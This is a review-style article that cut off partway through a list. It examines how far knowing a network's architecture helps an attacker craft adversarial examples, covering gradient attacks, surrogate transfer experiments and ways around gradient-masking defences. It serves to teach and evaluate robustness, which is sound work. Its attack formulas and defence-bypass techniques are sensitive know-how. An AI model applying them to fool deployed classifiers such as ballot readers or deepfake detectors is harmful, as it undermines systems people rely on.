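# Why knowing a network's architecture helps an attacker: adversarial examples for convolutional and recurrent networks

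## What are adversarial examples, and what can an attacker know about a model?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a trained model gives a wrong output, or a particular output that the attacker wants. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and adjusted the pixels until it labelled them as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The idea is older than the term. Researchers showed in 2004 how to get spam past linear filters, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) recount in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains.

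A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer typically multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The architecture specifies which layers the network has, their types and sizes, and how they connect. Training sets the weights. Two networks can share an architecture and differ in every weight, and a company can publish a network's architecture while keeping its weights private. An attacker may therefore know the architecture but not the weights, which raises the question of how much the architecture alone helps.

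### The attack as an optimisation problem

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the attacker's task as a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. Let $x$ be an image, $f(x)$ the label the network gives it, and $l$ the label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the change $r$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le x_i + r_i \le 1 \text{ for every pixel } i.$$

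The last condition keeps the result a valid image. An exact solution is hard to find, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a penalty. They minimised $c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}(x+r,\,l)$, where the loss falls as the network's output moves towards $l$. As Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a search over the constant $c$ then finds the value that yields the smallest successful change.

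Much later work turns the problem round: it fixes how large the change may be and asks how much damage fits inside that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label, $L$ for the loss, and $S$ for the set of allowed changes. Usually $S$ contains every change whose size is at most a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any label other than $y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network outputs the label the attacker picked, so the attacker lowers the loss towards that label instead of raising the loss on the right one. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (the letters stand for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), define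 the two goals in the same way for 164 attacks on image classifiers.

The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm. The $L_0$ norm counts how many inputs changed, the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single input. An $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, while an $L_0$ limit lets the attacker change only a few pixels, but by as much as black to white. Success rates under different norms are therefore not directly comparable.

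### Why many tiny changes add up

It is not obvious that a change nobody can see should move the output at all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain it with the simplest possible model, a linear score $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Suppose the attacker may change each of the $n$ inputs by at most $\varepsilon$. A change $\eta$ moves the score by $\sum_i w_i \eta_i$. That sum is largest when every term is positive, which happens when $\eta_i = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w_i)$. The score then moves by

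$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight. The change to each input stays at $\varepsilon$ however many inputs there are, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to $n$.

Suppose a 28-by-28 image, so $n = 784$, with weights that all have absolute value 0.05, and let $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The best change moves the score by 3.92, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.14. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

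The linear case also gives a first idea of how much partial knowledge helps. An attacker who knows only that the score is linear knows the form of the best change but not the signs of the weights. With the numbers above, guessing 60% of the signs correctly still produces a fifth of the maximum shift, about 0.78, which is more than five times the typical effect of noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easy to train, but this claim is too strong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which the original image and its adversarial version lay on different linear pieces of the network's function. The function was also more non-linear along the attack direction than along random ones. The arithmetic of small changes still explains how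 large an effect they can have, but in practice an attacker does better to recompute the direction along the way.

### Three basic gradient attacks

The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each input number. In a deep network, it plays the role that $w$ plays in the linear score. These attacks use the gradient to adjust the input while holding the weights fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights.

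The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attack requires one gradient computation. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a step of $\varepsilon = 0.25$ made a maxout network (a type with piecewise linear units) misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

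Projected gradient descent repeats the step with a smaller length $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The symbol $\Pi_{x+S}$ denotes projection, which moves the image back to the nearest point in the allowed set if a step takes it outside. The loss surface has many separate peaks, but when Mądry and colleagues started from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjecture that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better, though they acknowledge that isolated higher peaks could exist.

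The Jacobian-based method changes few inputs by a lot. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, start from the Jacobian, the table of rates $\partial F_j / \partial x_i$ at which each output $F_j$ changes with each input $x_i$. For a target class $t$ they compute two numbers per input: $a_i = \partial F_t/\partial x_i$, the effect on the target class, and $b_i = \sum_{j \ne t} \partial F_j/\partial x_i$, the combined effect on all the others. Each input then gets the score

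$$S_i = \begin{cases} a_i\,|b_i| & \text{if } a_i > 0 \text{ and } b_i < 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker increases the inputs with the highest score, recomputes the table, and repeats this until the target label appears or the limit on altered inputs is reached. Few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues search for pairs. A pixel with $a = 5$ and $b = 0.1$ fails, as does one with $a = -0.5$ and $b = -6$, but together they have $a = 4.5$ and $b = -5.9$ and pass. On a digit classifier, the method produced the target label 97.1% of the time and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, roughly 32 out of 784.

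All these formulas need the weights. The way Papernot and colleagues compute the Jacobian shows where the architecture comes in as well. If $H_k$ is the output of layer $k$, with weights $W_k$, offsets $b_k$ and non-linear function $f_k$, then

$$\frac{\partial H_k}{\partial x_i} = f_k'\big(W_k H_{k-1} + b_k\big) \odot \Big(W_k\,\frac{\partial H_{k-1}}{\partial x_i}\Big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The architecture fixes how many times this rule applies, which function $f_k$ is, and which entries of $W_k$ must be zero or equal to one another. The weights supply the remaining numbers. An attacker with the plan alone can write down the whole calculation but has to get the numbers from somewhere else.

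### Convolutional and recurrent networks

A convolutional network, the usual design for images, slides small filters over its input. The digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues attacked follows LeNet, an early convolutional network. Its first layer has 20 filters of 5 by 5 pixels. Each filter applies the same 25 weights at all 576 positions on a 28-by-28 image, whereas a single unit connected to every pixel would need 784 weights. A pooling layer then reduces each 2-by-2 block of results to one number, often the largest. The network repeats these two steps with 50 filters and ends in two fully connected layers, the last of which gives a probability for each of the ten digits.

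Later architectures are much deeper. They are grouped into families whose members share a design and differ mainly in depth and width. The VGG family stacks convolutional layers one after another. The ResNet family adds skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer and add it to the output, so that a block computes $x + g(x)$ instead of $g(x)$. The DenseNet family feeds each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

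A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a sound recording, one element at a time. It applies the same cell at every step:

$$h_t = \phi(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b).$$

Here $x_t$ is the element at step $t$, and $h_t$ is the hidden state, the numbers that store what the network has read so far. The weights $W$, $U$ and $b$ are the same at every step. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a widely used variant with gates that control what enters and leaves the stored state. Papernot and colleagues wrote their method for networks without loops, so to apply it to a recurrent network, an attacker must first unfold the network into a chain with one copy of the cell per time step.

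### What "white-box" lumps together

Security researchers usually call an attacker who knows everything about a model white-box, and one who knows little or nothing black-box. Full knowledge has several parts, and an attacker can have some without the others. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, separate these parts and ask which imply which. They treat each one as a source that the attacker can consult. One source dominates another if an attacker with access to the first can efficiently work out everything the second provides.

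The weights are the most informative thing an attacker can know about the model itself. An attacker who has them can run the network, read its output scores for any input, and see its architecture. An attacker who has only the scores and the exact architecture cannot necessarily work out the weights, because for a non-linear network, infinitely many sets of weights can agree with any finite number of queries. Knowing the exact architecture is more informative than having a list of possible architectures that includes it. Output scores are more informative than output labels, because the label is just the class with the highest score. The ordering is only partial because neither the scores nor the architecture can be computed from the other.

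In this scheme, "having the weights" is defined to include knowing the architecture, because the weights alone would not always show which non-linear function follows each layer.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum order each remaining part of the attacker's knowledge separately, from most to least. An attacker may have the training data, other samples from the same distribution, or only unrelated data. The attacker may know the whole training procedure or just one feature of it, such as the loss function. The attacker may also know a defence in full, know its method but not its settings, or have only a list of candidate defences.

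This ranking orders attackers by the information they have, and their success rates don't always follow it. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey of attacks on undefended models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an attack using only the model's output labels caused errors on 99.5% of images, and one using only its scores caused errors on 98.5%. Three attacks that sent no queries and used only a set of possible architectures averaged 72%, 80% and 93%. The attacks used different norms and budgets, so these rates are only roughly comparable. More importantly, those three attacks also relied on the target's training data and training procedure, so their results don't show the value of knowing the architecture alone. Fenaux and Kerschbaum complain that papers on such attacks assume knowledge of the training procedure but omit it when describing the attacker.

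The NIST taxonomy, whose current edition dates from March 2025, is coarser and not quite consistent. Its general definition of a white-box attacker includes knowledge of the training data as well as the architecture, but its chapter on adversarial examples requires only knowledge of the architecture and parameters (weights). The taxonomy also describes a range of grey-box attackers between white-box and black-box, including one who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. The chapter's definition would make that last attacker white-box. This definition makes more sense for adversarial examples, since none of the three attack formulas contains the training data.

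Research papers use the terms for an attacker's knowledge inconsistently. Papernot and colleagues count weights as part of the "architecture", so their statement that the attack needs only the architecture describes a white-box attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum point out that Mądry and colleagues used "black-box" both for attacks made with an independently trained copy of the target network and for attacks made with a different convolutional architecture. The attacker knows the exact architecture in the first case, but only a set of possible architectures in the second. To find out how much knowing the architecture helps an attacker, we have to separate three cases: white-box, where the attacker knows the architecture and weights; grey-box, where the attacker knows the architecture or its family but not the weights; and black-box, where the attacker knows neither.

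### Surrogates and transfer

A grey-box attacker cannot compute the target's gradient, but can compute the gradient of a surrogate, a substitute model whose weights the attacker has. The attacker trains or downloads the surrogate, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the resulting example to the target. If the target also gets the example wrong, the example has transferred. Some attackers first query the target and train the surrogate on its outputs, while others use several surrogates at once and send no queries.

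Szegedy and colleagues first measured how well adversarial examples transfer between networks, using small digit classifiers without convolution. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors on a network with two layers of 100 units, which made no errors on the unaltered images. Examples made for the smaller network caused 6.6% errors on the larger one. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors on either network. A linear classifier misclassified 23.8% of the examples from the 200-unit network, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images, so most of that error rate does not reflect transfer. Many later papers also count every misclassified image as an attack success, even though a strong ImageNet model may misclassify a quarter of unaltered images.

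The transfer of adversarial examples between models is consistent with the argument about signs, because the change only has to point in broadly the same direction as the target's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same task learn similar functions, and so have similar gradients. They found that when a maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, the two models chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. They acknowledge that this does not explain all of the transfer.

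An attacker who knows the target's architecture can build a surrogate to match it, but even an attacker who knows nothing about the target can choose or modify the surrogate's architecture so that its adversarial examples transfer better to networks in general. Suya and colleagues list several refinements of this second kind, including surrogates with skip connections and changes to the surrogate's non-linear functions. A higher success rate from a ResNet surrogate may therefore mean only that ResNets make good surrogates, not that knowing the target's architecture helped. To measure how much that knowledge helps, an experimenter has to keep the attack method and the training data fixed and vary only whether the surrogate comes from the target's family.

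## How much does knowing the architecture raise an attack's success?

In one early experiment on image classifiers, an attacker who knew the target's family raised the success rate by 4 percentage points, while in another, an attacker who had reconstructed nearly the exact architecture raised it by 50. Most of the difference comes from the attackers' goals and the baselines the experimenters chose.

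### Nineteen classifiers from five families

In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh et al. (2017) attacked 19 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from five families: SqueezeNet (small networks), VGG, VGG with batch normalisation (an extra step that rescales a layer's outputs), ResNet and DenseNet. The attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success.

An attacker with the target's weights made it misclassify every image. An attacker who knew only the target's architecture family ran the attack on other networks in that family, and the target misclassified 86.2% of the resulting images. An attacker who guessed the family from the target's answers to queries reached 85.7%. An attacker who did not know the family used one network from each of the five families and reached 82.2%. By this measure, knowing the family raised the success rate by 4 points, and having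 the weights as well raised it by another 14.

These rates include images that the networks misclassify without any attack, which average about 31% across the five families. If those images stayed misclassified under attack, the attacker who didn't know the family fooled the target on 74% of the images it had classified correctly, and the attacker who knew the family fooled it on 80%, a gain of about 6 points.

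Oh and colleagues also tested each family against every other family. In the table below, each column is a target family and each entry is the percentage of images misclassified. For the single-family rows, they always left one member of the family out of the surrogates. When the target came from the same family, it was the member left out.

| Surrogates | SqueezeNet | VGG | VGG, batch norm. | ResNet | DenseNet |
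|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 38 | 32 | 28 | 30 | 29 |
| SqueezeNet | 64 | 49 | 45 | 39 | 35 |
| VGG | 62 | 96 | 96 | 57 | 52 |
| VGG, batch norm. | 50 | 85 | 95 | 47 | 44 |
| ResNet | 64 | 72 | 78 | 87 | 77 |
| DenseNet | 58 | 63 | 70 | 76 | 90 |
| One from each family | 70 | 93 | 93 | 75 | 80 |

An attacker faces one target and chooses among surrogates, so the useful comparisons are between results in the same column. For a ResNet target, surrogates from the target's own family beat the mixed set by 12 points, and for a DenseNet target by 10. For the two VGG families, the advantage is only 2 or 3 points. Knowing the family did not help against a SqueezeNet target, where SqueezeNet surrogates did no better than ResNet surrogates and 6 points worse than the mixed set. The number of surrogates may explain this more than SqueezeNet's design does. The collection held only two SqueezeNets,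 so an attacker who knew the family had one surrogate, compared with five in the mixed set.

The mixed set also understates the value of knowing the family, because it always includes a network from the target's family. The 4 points are therefore the gain from concentrating on the right family instead of spreading effort over all five. When the attacker picks a wrong family, the misclassification rate averages 61% across the 20 such pairings in the table, about 25 points below the average for matching families.

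All of these results come from 100 images. A single entry near 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the half-point difference between guessing the family and knowing it is too small to distinguish from sampling error. The 4-point gain is an average over many targets, so it is probably more reliable than a single entry, but a different set of images could still change it.

### A targeted attack on ResNet-18

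In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) set the harder task of making ResNet-18, an 18-layer ResNet, output a particular wrong label. They drew 100 images from each of 10 ImageNet classes and made every adversarial example on four surrogates at once, varying only which surrogates they used.

With four VGG networks as surrogates, the attack on ResNet-18 had a success rate of 18.1%. Four DenseNets gave 25.5%, and a mixture of SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet and DenseNet gave 14.6%. Four other ResNets, with 34 to 152 layers, reached 43%. Hu and colleagues also built surrogates from an architecture they had reconstructed from the victim's memory traffic, and these reached 75.9%. The reconstruction did not determine every layer dimension, so these surrogates closely resembled ResNet-18 but were not exact copies.

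Knowing the family raised the attack's success by 17.5 points over the best surrogates of another design, and knowing nearly the whole architecture raised it by another 33. A second test, on a single pair of classes, was consistent with this. Hu and colleagues picked sets of four surrogates at random. The average set succeeded 17% of the time and the best 34%, and every random set that got above 20% contained a ResNet.

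### Why one gain is small and the other large

How much knowing the architecture helps probably depends most on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if the classifier picks any of the 999 wrong classes, so a perturbation in only roughly the right direction will often work. A targeted attack has to produce one particular class, and a perturbation computed on a poorly matched surrogate is much less likely to do that.

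In the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a standard attack to make adversarial images against four convolutional networks together, then tested the images on four vision transformers, which classify an image by relating its patches to one another. The attack succeeded 32% to 68% of the time when any wrong label counted, but less than 1% of the time on each transformer when the attacker needed a particular label, even though the targeted version ran for 300 steps instead of 10.

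The attack's success rate without knowledge of the family also limits how much that knowledge can add. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, the attacker already had a misclassification rate of 82.2% without knowing the family, so further knowledge could add at most 17.8 points. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the best surrogates of another design left 74.5 points to gain. Knowing the family removed 22% of the attack's remaining failures in one experiment and 23% in the other. The match is partly luck, since the two baselines differ, but it suggests that the value of knowing the family differs much less between the experiments than the gains in points do.

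Knowing the exact architecture removed 68% of the attack failures in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Oh and colleagues have no equivalent figure because their attackers knew either the architecture family or the weights, and none had a separately trained copy of the target.

The baselines differ as well. None of Hu and colleagues' three comparison sets contained a ResNet, whereas Oh and colleagues' mixed set always included a network from the target's family. The results for single families follow the same order in both experiments. Against ResNet targets, Oh and colleagues got 87% with ResNets, 76% with DenseNets and 57% with VGG networks. Hu and colleagues got 43%, 25.5% and 18.1% with the same families.

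But Hu and colleagues attacked only one victim. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on the 75.9% is only about 1.4 points, but this does not measure how much the result would vary from network to network. In the table above, the right family helped most against ResNets. The benefit might have been much smaller if the only victim had been a SqueezeNet.

### Same architecture, different weights

The cleanest test compares attacks made using a separately trained copy of the target with attacks made using a network of a different architecture, since neither network has the target's weights. Mądry and colleagues made this comparison for a digit classifier that they had defended with adversarial training, or training on adversarial examples made against the network itself. The classifier got 98.8% of unaltered digits right. A 40-step projected gradient descent attack reduced its accuracy to 93.2%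 using the classifier's own weights, 96.0% using the copy, and 96.4% using a different convolutional network. With a single-step attack, the different network was more effective than the copy, reducing accuracy to 95.4% rather than 96.8%.

Knowing the architecture therefore helped very little in that experiment, but the target was so robust that there was little to gain. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Mądry and colleagues kept the copy's architecture the same as the target's and varied its training. Their defended network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. A seven-step attack reduced this to 50.0% when it used the network's own weights, and to 64.2% when it used a copy that had gone through the same adversarial training. A copy with ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0%, so knowing the exact architecture helped the attacker very little when the copy was not trained like the target.

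Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, varied the conditions more systematically. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and balance (the proportion of the two classes in the training data). The surrogate and the target can match or differ in each, which gives eight cases. The researchers trained 72 networks to tell bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs or men from women. The training images came from Bing or Google, the architecture was AlexNet, ResNet-18 or an 11-layer VGG, and there were four class balances. They attacked only images the target had classified correctly, so ordinary errors don't inflate the success rates.

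All seven attacks did better in the four cases where the architectures matched. Alecci and colleagues describe the attacks as almost unsuccessful where the architectures differed. In those cases, crude changes to the image, such as covering part of it with a black square, beat the computed attacks more often than when the architectures matched.

When all three conditions match, the attack is white-box, so its success reflects knowledge of the weights as well as the architecture. In the other seven cases, the surrogate and the target have different weights. For example, a surrogate trained on Bing images cannot share its final weights with a target trained on Google images, yet the attacks still worked much better when the architectures matched. This is good evidence that knowing the architecture helps even without the weights, but the experiment may exaggerate how much. Alecci and colleagues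 fine-tuned existing models, so two networks with the same architecture probably started from the same pretrained weights. An attacker who trains a surrogate from scratch would not have that advantage.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, adapted the scheme to five detectors of faked faces and found smaller losses. Projected gradient descent succeeded 99.6% of the time when the surrogate was the target itself, and 89.8% when it was one of the other detectors. The rates were 71.7% and 56.5% for the fast gradient sign method, and 85.8% and 59.9% for an attack designed to fool deepfake detectors. These gaps of 10 to 26 points reflect knowing both the architecture and the weights, so knowing the architecture alone should help less.

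Serrano and colleagues also report "cross-dataset" results, but only the attacked images came from a new dataset, and the surrogates and targets had all trained on the same data. On the new images, projected gradient descent succeeded 65.1% of the time when the attacker used the target's own weights and 66.7% when the attacker used another detector's weights. These results are hard to interpret, because an attacker with the target's weights can compute the exact gradient for any image and should have kept a clear advantage.

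### What stronger attacks leave to gain

Attacks have improved a great deal since Oh and colleagues' experiment, which makes knowing the architecture less valuable. Wang and colleagues' benchmark tests more than a hundred attacks on the same 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255 in the $L_\infty$ norm, usually with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. A plain iterated version of the fast gradient sign method fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time. The strongest attack in the benchmark, which collects gradients over many randomly transformed versions of the image, fooled VGG-16 98.8% of the time and the four transformers 91% to 97% of the time.

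The attack already succeeds 98.8% of the time, so knowing everything about VGG-16 could add at most 1.2 points. Its perturbation budget is twice the common limit of 8/255, and a smaller budget would leave more room for improvement. Still, an attacker who will accept any wrong label now has little reason to find out the architecture of an undefended image classifier.

Targeted attacks, by contrast, still leave plenty of room for knowledge of the target to help. The best transformation-based attack in the benchmark reached the chosen label 100% of the time on ResNet-50, 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT, the original vision transformer. The strongest untargeted attack reached a chosen label only 19.7% of the time on VGG-16. The benchmark does not show how much of the gap knowing the architecture alone would close, because the ResNet-50 results are almost all white-box and no separately trained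 ResNet-50 serves as a target.

Using more surrogates can partly make up for not knowing the target. The iterated attack is often run with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. With momentum and ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the attack fooled the four transformers 15% to 28% of the time. With four convolutional surrogates, it fooled them 32% to 68% of the time, even though the attacker had learned nothing more about the target.

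The benchmark also shows why a high transfer rate need not mean that two architectures are alike. When the surrogate was ViT, an attack designed for transformers fooled VGG-16 80% of the time and the other three transformers only 61% to 75% of the time. VGG-16 is easy to fool, and Alecci and colleagues likewise found that VGG was the most vulnerable victim when the surrogate had a different architecture.

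In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested convolutional networks and vision transformers as both surrogates and targets. The surrogates were small members of four families, including DenseNet-121 and ViT-Tiny, and the targets were eight larger networks. Every architecture had one version with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They measured the target's accuracy on 2,000 attacked images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

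When the surrogate and the target both had ordinary training, the average accuracy was 32.9%. Attacks transferred especially well between closely related models, as from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201, from the smallest EfficientNet to the largest, and from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base. This supports the earlier finding that a surrogate from the target's family helps the attacker.

The surrogate's training made an even larger difference when the targets were adversarially trained. These targets classified roughly 59% to 69% of unaltered images correctly. Ordinary surrogates reduced their accuracy to 48.1%, and adversarially trained surrogates reduced it to 13.2%. Accuracy was 9.0% when both networks were adversarially trained convolutional networks and 12.0% when both were adversarially trained transformers. These averages imply about 22% for pairs that crossed between the two types, so matching the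 broad type of architecture still lowered accuracy by 10 to 13 points when both networks were adversarially trained. Adversarially trained surrogates also worked better than ordinary ones against ordinary targets, reducing accuracy to 26.6%. An attacker can use an adversarially trained surrogate without knowing anything about the target, but has to know or guess the target's family to choose a surrogate from it.

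### A recurrent network among other designs

Nearly all of these measurements concern images. There is less evidence for recurrent networks, although attacks on speech recognisers have often failed to transfer. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct comparison from engineering. A neural operator is a network that predicts a whole physical field, such as the pressure and velocity throughout a channel, from the conditions at its boundary. Roy and colleagues trained four designs to predict the flow in a heat exchanger from 102 numbers: the incoming fluid's speed and temperature, and the heat entering at 100 points along the wall. One design, S-DeepONet, reads the 100 heat values in order with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM.

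The attacker could change one of the 102 inputs within its normal operating range, and an attack counted as a success if the predicted field was off by at least 30%. Roy and colleagues searched for such changes by trial and error, without gradients. When they reapplied the changes that had worked against S-DeepONet, these succeeded 83% of the time on S-DeepONet and 2% to 6% of the time on the other three designs.

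The contrast is smaller than it looks. The test used only changes that had already succeeded, and the search had found one for 17% of the 310 test cases. The other designs are also hard to disturb by changing a single input. When Roy and colleagues searched against each of them directly, they succeeded in 9% to 25% of cases, and the 2% to 6% is more fairly compared with that range. The 83% also comes from S-DeepONet's own weights, so an experimenter would have to apply the same changes to a second, separately trained S-DeepONet to find out how much of it the architecture accounts for.

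Even so, some of what the search found follows from the design. When the attacker could change three inputs, the successful attacks on S-DeepONet concentrated on the last few heat values, which the GRU reads just before it produces its final hidden state. An attacker who knew only that the model was recurrent and the order in which it read its inputs would have had good reason to try changing those values first.

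## Why does knowing the architecture help?

An attacker who also has the weights can use the architecture to compute exact gradients with little computation and to work around components that block them. Without the weights, the attacker can still use the architecture to build a surrogate whose gradient points in a similar direction to the target's, although it is harder to establish how much of that similarity comes from the shared architecture.

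### Exact gradients at the price of two passes

With both the weights and the architecture, an attacker can run the network and differentiate it. The rule that Papernot and colleagues used works forwards from the input and has to track the effect of every input number separately. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, applies the same chain rule backwards from the loss. Let $z_k = W_k H_{k-1} + b_k$ be what layer $k$ computes before applying its non-linear function $f_k$, and let $g_k$ be the rates at which the loss changes with the layer's outputs. Then

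$$g_{k-1} = W_k^{\top}\big(f_k'(z_k) \odot g_k\big).$$

The attacker runs the network forwards once, storing every $z_k$, then applies this rule layer by layer until it reaches $g_0$, the gradient with respect to the input. Each step multiplies by the transpose of the layer's forward-pass matrix, so the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. One backward pass gives the rate of change for every pixel.

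An attacker who can only send queries and read scores has to estimate each rate by nudging one input number at a time:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x)}{h},$$

where $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ changes only input $i$. This takes one query for the unaltered image and one for each input number. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so one gradient takes 150,529 queries, and ten steps of projected gradient descent take about 1.5 million. With the weights and the architecture, the same ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes.

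In practice, query-only attacks avoid most of this work. Some estimate the slope along a few random directions, and others search at random without using a gradient. They can succeed very often, but they rely on much rougher information about each image.

### Components that block the gradient

An exact gradient helps an attacker only if following it raises the loss. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that several defences that seemed to withstand white-box attacks had only made the gradient useless. Some included a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Others changed the input or the network at random on every run, so the gradient from one run was misleading for the next. Still others chained so many computations together that the gradient shrank towards zero or became extremely large.

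Thermometer encoding is an example of a step with no useful derivative. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes only when the pixel value crosses a threshold, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding normally on the forward pass but replaced each jump with a smooth ramp on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many iterations. The forward pass has to stay exact. When they used an approximation on both passes, the attack was many times weaker against thermometer encoding and failed completely against another defence, PixelDefend.

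For a component that cleans up an image and returns something close to the original, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the simplest stand-in is no change at all. The attacker runs the cleaned image through the classifier $f$ and uses the gradient at that point:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f \text{ evaluated at } g(x).$$

Against randomness, the attacker averages. If $t$ is a random transformation of the input, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients,

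$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t\, \nabla_x f(t(x)),$$

so the attacker can draw several transformations, compute a gradient for each, and step in the mean direction. The attacker needs to know how the defence draws its random numbers, but not which numbers it will draw. For a defence that randomly switched off units inside the network, ten samples per step were enough.

The table compares the accuracy that four defences kept in their designers' own evaluations with the accuracy they kept against these attacks.

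| Component | Way round it | Designers' evaluation | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Smooth ramp on the backward pass | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from randomly chosen pixels or patches | Stand-in and averaging | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Averaging | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more probable ones | Stand-in on the backward pass | 46% | 9% |

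Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, seven of which relied on blocked gradients. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. Defense-GAN replaces an image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce, and the attack on it worked 45% of the time. The other two defences were versions of adversarial training.

Several of these components, including the encoding and the random resizing, have no trained weights, so an attacker who knows their design knows everything about them. An attacker who has the classifier's weights but hasn't noticed the extra component will compute a gradient of zero or the gradient of the wrong function. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defender should assume the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries.

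Later evaluations repeatedly found the same weakness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a test in which attacks adapted to thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 defeated all of them. Adversarial training has held up better, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and gives little protection against kinds of perturbation not used in training. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input and provides a mathematical guarantee of safety, but the guarantee usually covers only changes so small that larger ones can still go unnoticed by people.

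A defence may be hard to attack for reasons other than a blocked gradient. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports adapted attacks on defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One of them, Hyperprior, was a typical case of blocked gradients, and the adapted attacks defeated it. Two others, which reconstruct more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy. Against these two, an attack using the true gradient was the best or nearly the best tried, which would be surprising if the gradient were useless. At the large perturbation budget of 16/255, however, a substitute for the true gradient sometimes worked better, so these defences may also have blocked the gradient to some extent.

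Gradients can also vanish by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marked ballots, two trained convolutional networks output probabilities so close to 1 and 0 that they were rounded to exactly those values. The gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the correct one, so the rounding made it exactly zero. A gradient-based attack then can't change the input, which makes the network look robust. Computing the loss from the scores before they were converted to probabilities solved the problem.

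To catch such cases, Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- a single-step attack does better than an iterated one;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images;
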